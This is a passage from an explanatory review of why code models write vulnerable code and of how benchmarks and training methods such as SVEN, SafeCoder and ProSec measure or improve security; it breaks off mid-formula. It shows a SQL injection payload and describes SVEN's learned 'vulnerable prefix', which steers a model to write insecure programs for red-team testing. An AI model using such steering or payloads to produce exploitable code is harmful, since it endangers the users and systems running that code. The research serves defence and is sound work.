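# Training code models to write secure code, compared with securing their code at inference

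## Insecure code from language models and how it is measured

Language models write a growing share of new software, and their programs often do what the user asked but contain vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an early study that found vulnerabilities in about 40% of programs from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and another that found only 5 of 21 ChatGPT programs secure without further prompting.

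Developers can make language models' code more secure in two broad ways. They can train the model further, on secure and vulnerable programs, until it writes secure code by default. Or they can leave the model unchanged and add steps each time someone uses it, such as a security review, a scan or a rewrite. Training is mostly done once, while the extra steps must be repeated for every program. Comparing the two approaches is hard because the same model can look fairly safe or quite dangerous depending on how the evaluator measures security.

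### Why models write vulnerable code

Take a function that looks up a user in a database by name. Most databases accept commands in a language called SQL, and the obvious way to write the command is to join the name into a line of text:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

If the name is `alice`, the query finds Alice. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` instead, the first quotation mark closes the string early and the rest becomes part of the condition. Since '1'='1' is always true, the database returns every user. This attack is SQL injection. It has the number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of types of software weakness, which the organisation MITRE maintains. The repair is a parameterized query:

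```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The database receives the name separately, as data that can never become part of the command, so the odd name now matches nobody.

A model that has only been pretrained tends to continue code the way public code usually continues. The security company Veracode argues in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) that public repositories contain thousands of queries built by joining strings and far fewer parameterized ones, especially in older projects, so models learn the more common, unsafe pattern. Veracode offers the same explanation for models' poor results in Java, which has a great deal of old public code, but calls this a hypothesis.

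Later training does little to correct the habit. Developers mostly reward a model for code that compiles, passes unit tests and pleases users, and the two versions above score nearly the same on those measures because both find a customer named Alice. The apostrophe in a name like O'Brien would break the joined string, but a test suite catches this only if it includes such a name.

Lack of security knowledge explains little of the insecure code that models write. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that also reports experiments, tested models on 6,382 questions built from two established catalogs of secure-coding rules. Models scored far above chance, and those that scored higher also tended to write more secure code. But they were much worse at writing secure code than at answering the questions, and a model could identify the right principle in a question and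 still fail to apply it in a program. This is moderately encouraging for both training and inference-time methods, since much of the work is getting models to apply principles they can already identify.

### Changing the weights or adding steps

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Post-training is any training after pretraining, and security alignment is post-training meant to make a model write secure code without a request for it. Three methods recur:

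- In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example answers, say the parameterized query, and adjust the weights so that it becomes more likely to produce them.
- Preference optimization uses preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the parameterized query relative to that of the joined string.
- In reinforcement learning the model writes its own programs, a check scores each one, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. If the check consists only of functional tests, the joined string earns as much as its repair.

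Inference is the use of a finished model, whose weights no longer change. Patir and colleagues sort the ways to secure code at this stage by when they act. A developer can put advice or retrieved examples into the prompt, block insecure continuations while the model is writing, or check the draft afterwards and have the model revise it. An agentic workflow is a multi-step procedure in which models and tools draft, check and revise code. A repair loop is an agentic workflow that returns reported flaws to the model for another attempt, up to a set number of rounds. For the database query, a scanner would flag the joined string, the model would receive the warning and rewrite the line, and the scanner would run again.

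According to Patir and colleagues, each approach has characteristic weaknesses. Trained behaviour persists, but training needs labelled programs or a reward, can make the code less functional, and carries over unevenly to other models and CWEs. Feedback after a draft can draw on evidence about that particular program, such as a crash or a successful attack, but it takes a lot of computation and catches only what the tool or test covers.

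### Static analyzers and exploit tests

A static analyzer, such as CodeQL, Semgrep or Bandit, looks for flaws by reading code without running it. An analyzer might check the vulnerable query with a rule that traces user input into a string and from there into `execute`. Static analysis is quick, and in principle it covers paths through the program that no test would run.

Analyzers work only for the languages and frameworks that their makers support. They also raise false alarms and can miss many real flaws. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a check of Copilot's code by the team behind SecurityEval, an earlier benchmark. CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of the samples, while people reading the same samples found it in 74%.

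An exploit test runs the program and tries a specific attack on it. For the query, the test would fill a table with a few users, submit `' OR '1'='1` as the name, and fail the program if any rows came back. A successful attack shows that the program is vulnerable, but a program that passes may still be open to other attacks, so *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) describes exploit tests as giving an upper bound on security. Someone also has to devise the attacks for each task, which probably helps explain why benchmarks of this type have hundreds of tasks rather than tens of thousands.

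### Three rates and an example

Suppose a model writes 100 programs. Functional tests show that 70 of them work, and 42 of those 70 also pass the security tests. Three rates follow:

- The pass rate is the share of all programs that work, here 70%.
- The secure-pass rate is the share of all programs that work and are also secure, here 42%.
- The secure share is the share of *working* programs that are secure, here 42 out of 70, or 60%.

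Papers use many names for the pass rate and the secure-pass rate. Vero and colleagues call them pass@1 and sec_pass@1, where the 1 means one attempt per task.

An evaluator might instead skip the functional tests and run a static analyzer over all 100 programs. If the analyzer judges the 70 working programs perfectly, it clears 42 of them. It may also clear some or all of the 30 broken ones, since a function that returns nothing contains no query to attack. The evaluator could then report that up to 72% of the programs are secure, although only 42 are both working and secure. If the analyzer also missed real flaws, the reported figure would be even higher.

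The distortion gets worse when somebody tries to improve the model. Imagine that security training makes it leave out difficult features, so that only 50 programs work, of which 40 are secure:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 70% | 50% |
| Secure-pass rate | 42% | 40% |
| Secure share | 60% | 80% |
| Highest possible figure from the analyzer alone | 72% | 90% |

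The training greatly improved the analyzer's count and raised the secure share by 20 points, but a developer who asks for 100 programs now gets two fewer that both work and are secure. The secure share is still useful to someone who keeps only working code, because it measures how much of that code is safe. It isn't enough on its own to judge the training, and this limitation has been central to stricter re-tests of security-trained models.

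### Three benchmarks that test function and security together

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses a program's behaviour to judge both its function and its security. As Santos de Moura and colleagues describe it, the benchmark has 119 tasks covering 31 CWEs in five languages (C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python). Each task asks for a single function that involves a security-relevant operation, without mentioning security. CWEval then runs the program on functional tests and an attack input. Every task comes with two reference solutions, one that works but is not secure and one that is both functional and secure, which shows that the two goals are compatible. Because the tasks are small, the results mostly reflect the model rather than the tools around it.

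BaxBench sets much larger tasks, in which the model has to write a complete, working back end for a web application. The back end is the part that runs on the server and answers requests from strangers, so its flaws are exposed to anyone. Vero and colleagues wrote 28 scenarios and paired each with 14 programming frameworks across six languages, for a total of 392 tasks. The evaluators start each program in an isolated container, run functional tests, and then attack it. Some exploits use only the public interface, for example to reach a restricted file. Others inspect what the application left behind, such as badly stored passwords in its database. A scenario has exploits for 3.3 CWEs on average, and the program fails if any exploit succeeds.

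When Vero and colleagues tested 11 models in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the highest pass rate, at 60%, but the smaller o3-mini had the highest secure-pass rate, at 35%. Attacks succeeded against roughly half of the working programs. Those models are now out of date, but papers on secure code still use their benchmark.

SusVibes tests whether coding agents write secure code when they add features to existing software. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, collected 186 feature requests from real open-source Python projects, covering 79 CWEs. They started from commits (recorded changes to a project) in which programmers had fixed a vulnerability. For each commit, they went back to the version just before the fix, deleted the vulnerable feature, and had an AI agent write a request that describes only what the feature should do. The coding agent under test must then rebuild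 the feature inside the project. On average, the project has 236,000 lines of code and the reference solution has 175.

The projects' own programmers wrote the tests, and Zhao and colleagues checked them by running them on three versions of each project. Both the functional and the security tests had to fail on the version without the feature. The original vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass both. They also reviewed the security tests by hand, because a test written for one fix can reject a different fix that is just as safe. The tasks are realistically hard, because a human programmer got each one wrong at least once. The best agent in the original paper produced working code for 57% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%.

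### Where models stood in 2026

The most recent broad figures come from Veracode, which runs and pays for its own tests and sells the kind of scanner they rely on. In its spring update, the company described 80 function-writing tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python that target four flaws. The prompts contain no security instruction, and Veracode's own static analyzer judges the resulting code. In a press release of October 29, 2026, Veracode (2026) reported that the code was secure 62% of the time on average, up from 56% in July. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest score, 73%.

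Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, went through the October figures and found the gain softer than the headline. Veracode tested 18 models in October and 11 in July, so part of the rise may come from stronger newcomers and not from any model improving. The results by type of flaw barely moved:

| Flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
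| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

Vonk also noticed that the four October figures average about 50%, well below 62%, and that Veracode does not explain the difference. The four spring figures similarly average 49% against a headline figure of 55%, even though the flaws should carry equal weight because the design had five tasks for every pairing of language and flaw. The October release also gives the previous high as 68%, but Veracode's spring update had already put OpenAI's GPT-5 models with extended reasoning at 70% to 72%.

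The division between easy and hard flaws seems more reliable than the averages. Models now usually parameterize database queries, but they usually fail to prevent cross-site scripting, in which untrusted text runs as code in a web page, and log injection, in which an attacker inserts line breaks into a log to forge entries. Veracode attributes these failures to the need to follow data through many functions and files, but that can't be the full explanation because its own tasks ask for one function at a time. Santos de Moura and colleagues, who used CWEval and real attack inputs, also found that most models wrote code vulnerable to log injection on single-function tasks. Perhaps public code rarely strips line breaks before logging, so models have few examples to learn from, but neither group tested this.

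Santos de Moura and colleagues found a more encouraging overall trend than Veracode had before October. They generated 380,800 programs with 32 models from seven families, and in every family the newest flagship wrote more working, secure code than the oldest. No family closed the gap between its pass rate and its secure-pass rate. Some of the newest proprietary models also did worse on memory and integer errors that their predecessors had handled, so an upgrade can reintroduce a particular flaw even while the average improves.

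The other large set of figures from 2026 is much bleaker. Checkmarx, which also sells application-security tools, paid for a study by Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report, published in July. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Kabanov gave 200 tasks to four models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks came from SusVibes and from CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short snippets with its own static detector. The models produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, and code that both worked and was secure 24% to 36% of the time.

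Lagonsin presents 24% to 36% as a share of all answers, which would make it a secure-pass rate. *The Weather Report*, a page by the funder, Checkmarx, gives the same numbers as a share of the working code, which would make them a secure share and put the secure-pass rate somewhere between 20% and 34%. The two readings differ by only a few points because the pass rates are high, but the difference could be large for a weaker model.

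GPT-5.5 had the top score in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) in July, at 68%, but scored no higher than 36% that month in Kabanov's study, which Checkmarx funded. The scores are compatible because the tests differ. Veracode's analyzer checks short functions for four kinds of flaw, two of which models mostly avoid, while many of Kabanov's tasks are set in large projects, at places where a human programmer had already written insecure code. Both funders profit from worry about AI-written code, but Checkmarx left the design and conclusions to Kabanov, and SusVibes at least is a public benchmark with tests that others can rerun.

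Kabanov also tested ways to make the models' code more secure. On the repository tasks, a reminder to follow good security practice added 1 to 8 percentage points. Telling the models to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Having the model list likely threats before writing raised the share of working and secure answers to between 43% and 49%. A dedicated security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%, using four to five times as much compute as generating the code alone. In several cases that Kabanov audited, the model named the exact defence in its plan but left it out of the program.

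## SVEN and SafeCoder: training on vulnerable code and its repair

When programmers fix a vulnerability in an open-source project, the project's history keeps both the flawed code and its repair. The first methods for security alignment used these records as training examples. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, which steers a model with a small set of learned vectors and leaves its weights unchanged. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder, which mixes security examples into the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Both methods were developed at ETH Zurich and rely on the observation that whether a program is secure usually depends on a few tokens.

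### Mining pairs from commits

A commit that fixes a vulnerability contains two versions of the same function. Ideally they do the same job and differ only in the repair. For the database query described earlier, a pair might look like this, with the repair written on two lines to match the original:

```python
# before the repair
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)

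# after the repair
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
cursor.execute(query, (name,))
```

He and Vechev started from three existing collections of vulnerability fixes and found that many entries would teach a model the wrong thing. One collection included a commit that only changed a directory name, because its makers had searched commit messages for keywords such as "path" and "fix". Other commits mixed a real repair with unrelated tidying, or relied on a function that exists in only one project. He and Vechev inspected the commits by hand and kept 803 pairs in Python, C and C++, covering nine CWEs. About a quarter of the pairs concern SQL injection.

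A model trained on 15,207 unfiltered pairs, about 19 times as many as were selected, was worse at both security and ordinary programming than the model trained on the selected pairs.

Manual inspection is too slow for a much larger collection, so He and colleagues automated the search for SafeCoder. They began with more than 145 million commits from public GitHub projects. A fast filter kept commits whose messages contained security keywords, unless they changed too many lines or files, which left about 150,000. They then ran CodeQL on each project as it stood before and after the commit. CodeQL could analyse about 25,000 of the projects, and in 1,211 cases it found a particular type of vulnerability before the commit and none of that type afterwards.

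Two CWEs dominated these cases. After rebalancing and cleaning, He and colleagues had 465 pairs in six languages, covering 23 CWEs. GPT-4 then wrote a short instruction for each pair, describing what both versions do without mentioning security, so the model is trained to write the secure version even when the instruction doesn't request it. Adding SVEN's 803 pairs brought the total to 1,268 training examples covering 25 CWEs.

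### Marking what the repair changed

The programs in SafeCoder's mined pairs average 367 tokens, the words or word fragments that language models read and write. The repair changes about 9% of these tokens. The rest are the same in both versions, so they don't distinguish secure code from vulnerable code. If training rewarded every token of the repaired program and penalized every token of the vulnerable one, it would both reward and penalize the shared tokens.

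Both methods therefore compare the two versions and build a mask, a list with a 1 for each token in the changed code and a 0 for every other token. For the repaired version, SVEN identifies changes character by character. In the query example, the mask would have 1s for roughly the placeholder `?` and the added argument `, (name,)`, and 0s for `SELECT * FROM users`. For the vulnerable version, SVEN marks whole changed lines, which in this example means both lines.

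SVEN marks the vulnerable version by line because many repairs only add code, such as a call that neutralizes dangerous characters. A comparison by character would then mark nothing in the vulnerable version, and the model would get no example of what to avoid. He and Vechev also tried marking both versions by character, marking both by line, and using no mask. Their mixture gave the best results, and training without a mask gave the worst security.

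### SVEN: learned prefixes on a frozen model

As a language model processes a prompt, it stores a set of numbers for each token, called hidden states, which influence everything it generates afterwards. SVEN places a few extra hidden states, called a prefix, before the prompt. The prefix affects the model's output as earlier text would, but it doesn't correspond to any actual words. Training adjusts only the prefix and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

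For the open model CodeGen-2.7B, the prefix takes up the space of eight tokens and adds about 0.1% to the model's 2.7 billion parameters. Training it took an hour. SVEN doesn't change the model's weights, but it belongs with the training methods because the prefix is learned once and then works for every later program.

He and Vechev train two prefixes together, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code. The vulnerable prefix lets researchers test how easily someone could make a model write unsafe programs, and also serves as a contrast during training. Training adjusts the prefixes to reduce three quantities called losses. Let $x_t$ be the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ the text before it, $m_t$ its value in the mask, $c$ the label of the training program (secure or vulnerable) and $\bar{c}$ the opposite label. $P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)$ is the probability of the token when the model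 uses the prefix for $c$.

The first loss is the usual one for language models, applied only to the marked tokens:

$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_t m_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)$$

This loss falls as the matching prefix makes the marked tokens more likely. Training on the repaired query makes the model more likely to produce the `?` placeholder and the separate argument under the secure prefix, while training on the vulnerable query makes it more likely to join the strings under the vulnerable prefix.

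The second loss contrasts the two prefixes:

$$L_{\text{CT}} = -\sum_t m_t \log \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)}{P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) + P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \bar{c})}$$

Suppose both prefixes initially give the `?` a probability of 0.2. The first loss is 1.61 and the contrast loss is 0.69. If training raised both probabilities to 0.8, the first loss would drop to 0.22, but the contrast loss would stay at 0.69 because the two probabilities would still be equal. The contrast loss falls to 0.06 if the secure prefix gives 0.8 and the vulnerable one 0.05. It isn't enough by itself either, because it would also be small if the secure prefix gave 0.02 and the vulnerable one 0.001, and the model would then hardly ever write the placeholder.

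The third loss covers the unmarked code. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t (1 - m_t)\, \text{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}, c)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The second distribution comes from the original model, without a prefix. At `SELECT`, for example, the loss grows if the prefix changes the model's next-token probabilities. The full objective is $L_{\text{LM}} + w_{\text{CT}} L_{\text{CT}} + w_{\text{KL}} L_{\text{KL}}$, where the two weights set the balance between security and preserving the model's original behaviour.

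He and Vechev argue that the KL loss does not conflict with the other two losses because it applies to different tokens. But all three adjust the same few vectors, and the paper's experiments show a trade-off. The model wrote fewer correct programs when the contrastive loss had too much weight, and gained less security when the KL loss did.

### What SVEN achieved

To test security, He and Vechev adapted 18 unfinished programs from the early study of GitHub Copilot's code. Each could easily be completed in a way that introduces one of the nine CWEs. They had the model complete each program 25 times, removed duplicates and completions that didn't compile, and checked the rest with CodeQL. CodeGen-2.7B's code passed this check 59.1% of the time. The secure prefix raised this to 92.3%, and the vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8%. The secure prefix also raised the rate for versions of CodeGen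 with 350 million and 6.1 billion parameters from about 60% to more than 85%.

The gain varied by task. On a task that removes an email address from a database, the share of secure completions rose from about two thirds to 100%. On a C task that requires a check for failed memory allocation, it rose from zero to just under half. On a task involving memory that the program has already released, it fell by 11 percentage points.

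When He and Vechev asked CodeGen for secure code by putting the comment "The following code is secure" before the task, they saw no effect. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, so the result is weak evidence about prompting a modern assistant, but it does show that a learned prefix can have an effect when the corresponding words do not. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, later compared seven ways of training a small number of parameters. They found that prompt tuning, a close relative of SVEN's prefixes, worked best, raising the secure rate of the larger CodeGen2 16B from 67% to 81%.

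SVEN also reduced some types of flaws that its training data didn't cover. On four such CWEs, the secure rate rose from 53.4% to 77.1%, and on another thirteen, from 49.1% to 57.3%. In one case the model switched to `yaml.safe_load`, a safe way to read a common type of configuration file, though this function never appears in the training pairs. He and Vechev suspect the model generalized from other functions whose names begin with `safe_`.

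The evidence that SVEN preserved functional correctness is weaker. He and Vechev measured it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with unit tests. CodeGen-2.7B solved 14.0% of them in one attempt without the prefix and 11.7% with it. This is a drop of about a sixth, though they describe such reductions as minor.

HumanEval's tasks also differ from those in the security test, so the two scores don't measure how many programs both worked and were secure. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) re-tested SVEN with both checks on the same programs. On one cross-site scripting task, it reports that all of SVEN's code was secure but only 4% of it also worked, compared with 18% for plain CodeGen.

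### SafeCoder: security as part of instruction tuning

Most people use instruction-tuned models, which have had supervised fine-tuning on a wide range of requests and good answers. Jingxuan He and colleagues found that instruction tuning made code only slightly more secure, so their method, SafeCoder, adds security examples to the same training run. Unlike SVEN, SafeCoder changes the model itself.

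For an ordinary request $i$ with answer $o$, the loss is the standard one:

$$L_{\text{std}} = -\sum_t \log P(o_t \mid o_{<t}, i)$$

A security example has one instruction and two programs, $o^{\text{sec}}$ and $o^{\text{vul}}$, each with its own mask. Its loss is the sum of two parts:

$$L_{\text{sec}} = -\sum_t m^{\text{sec}}_t \log P(o^{\text{sec}}_t \mid o^{\text{sec}}_{<t}, i)$$

$$L_{\text{vul}} = -\sum_t m^{\text{vul}}_t \log\big(1 - P(o^{\text{vul}}_t \mid o^{\text{vul}}_{<t}, i)\big)$$

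The first part makes the marked secure tokens more likely. The second is an unlikelihood loss, which penalizes the model for giving a high probability to the marked vulnerable tokens. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the quotation mark and plus sign that start joining the name into the query, the loss there is 2.30, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.1. This loss serves the same purpose as SVEN's contrast loss but doesn't need a second, deliberately insecure model for comparison.

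SafeCoder draws training examples at random from the combined ordinary and security data and applies the loss for each example's type. The ordinary data is meant to protect the model's general ability. Training on security examples alone would not penalize a decline in other abilities, so updates that favour parameterized queries might damage the model's ability to sort a list or answer a history question. With ordinary examples in the mix, such damage raises the standard loss, and later updates correct it. SVEN protects general ability with a KL loss that ties the model to its old predictions, which came from an insecure model, whereas SafeCoder has no such constraint.

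He et al. used about 33,000 ordinary examples for code-specialized models and 18,000 for general ones. They repeated security examples for rare combinations of CWE and programming language so that each combination appeared at least 20 or 40 times.

They tested six open models on 60 programming tasks, including SVEN's, with CodeQL again judging security:

| Model | Secure, before instruction tuning | Secure, ordinary tuning | Secure, SafeCoder | HumanEval, ordinary tuning | HumanEval, SafeCoder |
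|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6% | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3% | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0% | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 67.1% | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 55.8% | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5% | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

SafeCoder raised security by 21 to 30 points compared with ordinary tuning. He et al. call this "security-for-free", which is nearly right, though HumanEval scores fell by 1 to 3 points for all six models. Results were mixed on MBPP, another set of programming problems, and scores on general-knowledge questions barely changed.

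The SafeCoder paper compared its method with SVEN's way of preserving a model's ability by training two of the models on the same security data with a KL loss, at eight different loss weights. As these models became more secure, they wrote fewer correct programs, while SafeCoder did well on both measures. The experiment differed from the published version of SVEN because it trained all the model's parameters instead of a prefix and replaced the contrast loss with the unlikelihood loss. These changes make it a fairly clean comparison between the KL penalty and mixing in ordinary data, which worked better.

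A practical disadvantage of SafeCoder is that it has to be part of instruction tuning, and He and colleagues did not extend it to assistants that have already been tuned. They also tested the simplest inference-time alternative, a sentence in the prompt asking for secure code. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct rose from 63.3% to 67.8%, or to 71.0% when the prompt named the exact weakness to avoid. The three open models gained 2 to 8 points from one or the other of these requests. The newer models Kabanov tested in 2026 gained about as little from a general reminder.

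### Which parts of SafeCoder mattered

He and colleagues retrained two models with one component missing at a time:

| Version | StarCoder-1B, secure | Phi-2, secure |
|---|---|---|
| Full SafeCoder | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| Without the unlikelihood loss | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| Without masks | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Without the 465 newly mined pairs | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| Ordinary instruction tuning only | 62.9% | 69.9% |

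The reduced versions scored within about two points of full SafeCoder on HumanEval. The masks and the unlikelihood loss both clearly improved security, but the data mattered most. Phi-2 trained on SVEN's pairs alone was no more secure on these 60 tasks than Phi-2 with no security training. Most of the tasks involve combinations of CWE and language that SVEN's data lacks.

Training on SafeCoder's full dataset also did not reliably improve security on CWEs outside that dataset. On tasks with such CWEs, including log injection, it raised Mistral-7B's secure rate from 57.7% to 67.4%, lowered StarCoder-1B's from 61.4% to 57.4%, and hardly changed the other two models' rates. SVEN generalized somewhat better in its own tests, but those tests used different models and some different tasks.

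SafeCoder made StarCoder-1B's code much less secure on a few tasks that the training data covered. The model wrote secure SQL queries in Go 81% of the time after ordinary tuning, but only 5% of the time after SafeCoder. For hashing a password in Python, the rate fell from 97% to 3%. Without the mined pairs, the same model had scored 100% and 93% on these two tasks, so some of the new pairs probably taught it to write insecure code. These failures don't show in the 92% average, and a developer who worked mainly in Go would be worse off.

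He and colleagues used CodeQL both to determine which mined commits counted as repairs and to check whether the trained model's code was secure, which is a further reason for caution. A flaw that CodeQL can't detect would be missed in both training and evaluation. They also adapted many of the test tasks from examples in CodeQL's repository, though they chose ones that differ from the training data. The high scores show that SafeCoder taught models to write code that passes CodeQL's checks, mostly for familiar kinds of flaw, so they may overstate how well the code would resist an attacker.

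### Files, functions, blocks or lines

SVEN and SafeCoder both train on functions. Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, asked how much surrounding code a training example should contain. They collected 4,900 vulnerability-fixing commits from 580 C and C++ projects and prepared the repaired code in four forms: the whole file, the changed functions, the nearest enclosing blocks (such as the body of a loop) and only the changed lines. Their training was simpler than SafeCoder's, with no masks and no penalty for vulnerable code.

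They fine-tuned two models with seven billion parameters, CodeGen2 and CodeLlama, using two techniques that train few parameters. The better known is LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Each model then wrote 780 programs in C and 780 in C++, and CodeQL checked those that compiled. These are the LoRA results for the two combinations with the largest gains:

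| Training data | CodeGen2 in C: compiled | Compiled and secure | Secure share of compiled | CodeLlama in C++: compiled | Compiled and secure | Secure share of compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 403 | 56.0% | 643 | 384 | 59.7% |
| Files | 708 | 416 | 58.8% | 601 | 369 | 61.4% |
| Functions | 696 | 418 | 60.1% | 527 | 343 | 65.1% |
| Blocks | 711 | 444 | 62.4% | 577 | 356 | 61.7% |
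| Lines | 685 | 405 | 59.1% | 535 | 318 | 59.4% |

Functions and blocks generally worked best. Whole files contain a lot of code unrelated to the repair, and Li and colleagues suggest that smaller pieces help the model focus on the repair itself. Single lines probably give too little context to show when a repair is needed.

The columns for CodeLlama also show that measuring security only among programs that compile can be misleading. Training on functions raised the secure share by more than five points, but so many more programs failed to compile that the number of secure ones fell from 384 to 343. Training on the other three forms of data also lowered the number of secure programs. But CodeLlama produced 421 secure C++ programs after training on blocks with the second technique, IA3, which adjusts even fewer parameters than LoRA.

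Li and colleagues examined the programs that no longer compiled and found that the most common mistake was using undeclared names. A function cut out of a large project uses many names defined elsewhere, so the model may have learned to do this from the training data.

CodeLlama's score on a C++ version of HumanEval hardly changed after LoRA training, and Li and colleagues concluded that their training did not harm functional correctness. But on the security tasks, the same kind of training produced up to 116 more programs that would not compile. SVEN and SafeCoder relied on similar general benchmarks to show that they had preserved functional correctness, so they could have missed a loss of this kind.

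More data did not reliably help either. Li and colleagues varied the number of commits from 100 to 507 for one type of flaw, memory buffer errors. With LoRA, the share of CodeGen2's C programs that were secure rose from 62.5% to 79.2%, while the share for C++ fell from 81.2% to 62.5%. Each figure is based on at most 90 programs, so some of the change is noise.

*An Exploratory Study on Fine tuning Large Language Models* (2026), the extended version that Li and colleagues published in *Empirical Software Engineering*, covers four models and adds full fine-tuning. The largest gains remained modest, at 6.4% in C and 5.0% in C++, and functions and blocks were still the best training data. Models trained with LoRA wrote more secure code than models that only received security-related prompts.

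These gains are far below the 33 points that SVEN added to CodeGen-2.7B. SafeCoder's ablations suggest that the lack of masks and vulnerable examples explains part of the difference, and He and Vechev's hand-picked data may explain more of it. Nobody has isolated the causes, because the studies also used different models and tasks.

SVEN's pairs are still useful as a benchmark, and *SynthFix* (2026) used them to test automatic vulnerability repair. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, extended the focus on individual tokens to reinforcement learning, using new pairs built from real vulnerabilities. But mining commits for examples is slow. SafeCoder got fewer than 500 pairs from 145 million commits, and some of them appear to be harmful. Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt, Synthesize, Fine-Tune*, considered SafeCoder's data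 too limited and unbalanced, so they generated the vulnerable and secure programs automatically.

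## ProSec and localized preference optimization: teaching a model to prefer the secure program

SafeCoder needs real repaired vulnerabilities, which are scarce, and it has to be part of instruction tuning. Developers now train most models further afterwards, so to secure a finished model with SafeCoder they would have to redo the instruction tuning and all later training.

In *ProSec*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2025) tried to remove both limits. They had a model write its own vulnerable programs, paired each one with a repair, and trained the finished model to prefer the repair. In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, Hasan and colleagues (2025) asked a stronger model for both programs in each pair and concentrated the training on the tokens that differ, a method they call localized preference optimization (LPO). Both teams used static analyzers to build the training data and to judge the trained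 models, which makes their security figures hard to interpret.

### How ProSec builds its pairs

Ordinary coding requests rarely lead to vulnerable code. A request to sort a list, for example, gives a model no opportunity for SQL injection. ProSec therefore has a language model use CWE descriptions to write coding tasks in which a given weakness is likely to appear. For SQL injection, the task might be to build a page that searches a customer table for whatever a visitor types. The task doesn't ask for insecure code, but the insecure pattern is an easy way to complete it. Xu and colleagues report that such tasks produced 25 times as much vulnerable code as a normal instruction-tuning dataset.

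The pipeline then has five steps:

1. The target model, which is the model that the developer wants to secure, writes programs for these tasks.
2. A static analyzer scans the programs and picks out the vulnerable ones.
3. A language model repairs each of them.
4. The analyzer scans the repairs, and those it clears become the preferred half of a preference pair. For the customer search, a pair might contain the joined string and the parameterized query.
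5. The developer adds pairs for ordinary coding tasks and runs preference optimization on the finished model.

The ordinary pairs in the last step protect the model's general coding ability. If every pair favoured the more cautious program, the model might learn to write all code cautiously and add needless checks even to a function that sorts a list.

Because the vulnerable programs come from the target model, the data reflects mistakes that this model makes. A model that already parameterizes its queries would contribute few SQL pairs and more pairs covering the mistakes it still makes. The resulting dataset was seven times as large as the previous one. However, a developer who follows the method strictly has to generate new data for every model.

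The analyzer comes from CyberSecEval, a benchmark that Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta introduced in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023). The analyzer uses 189 rules to search for insecure patterns from 50 CWEs in eight languages. Bhatt and colleagues also used it to find insecure passages in open-source code, which they turned into the benchmark's tasks. The same analyzer thus shaped ProSec's training data, the test tasks and the test scores.

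### The loss

ProSec uses an existing method of preference optimization called SimPO. Let $x$ be the request, $y^+$ the secure program and $y^-$ the vulnerable one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, writes program $y$ in response to $x$, and $|y|$ is the program's length in tokens. For one pair, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

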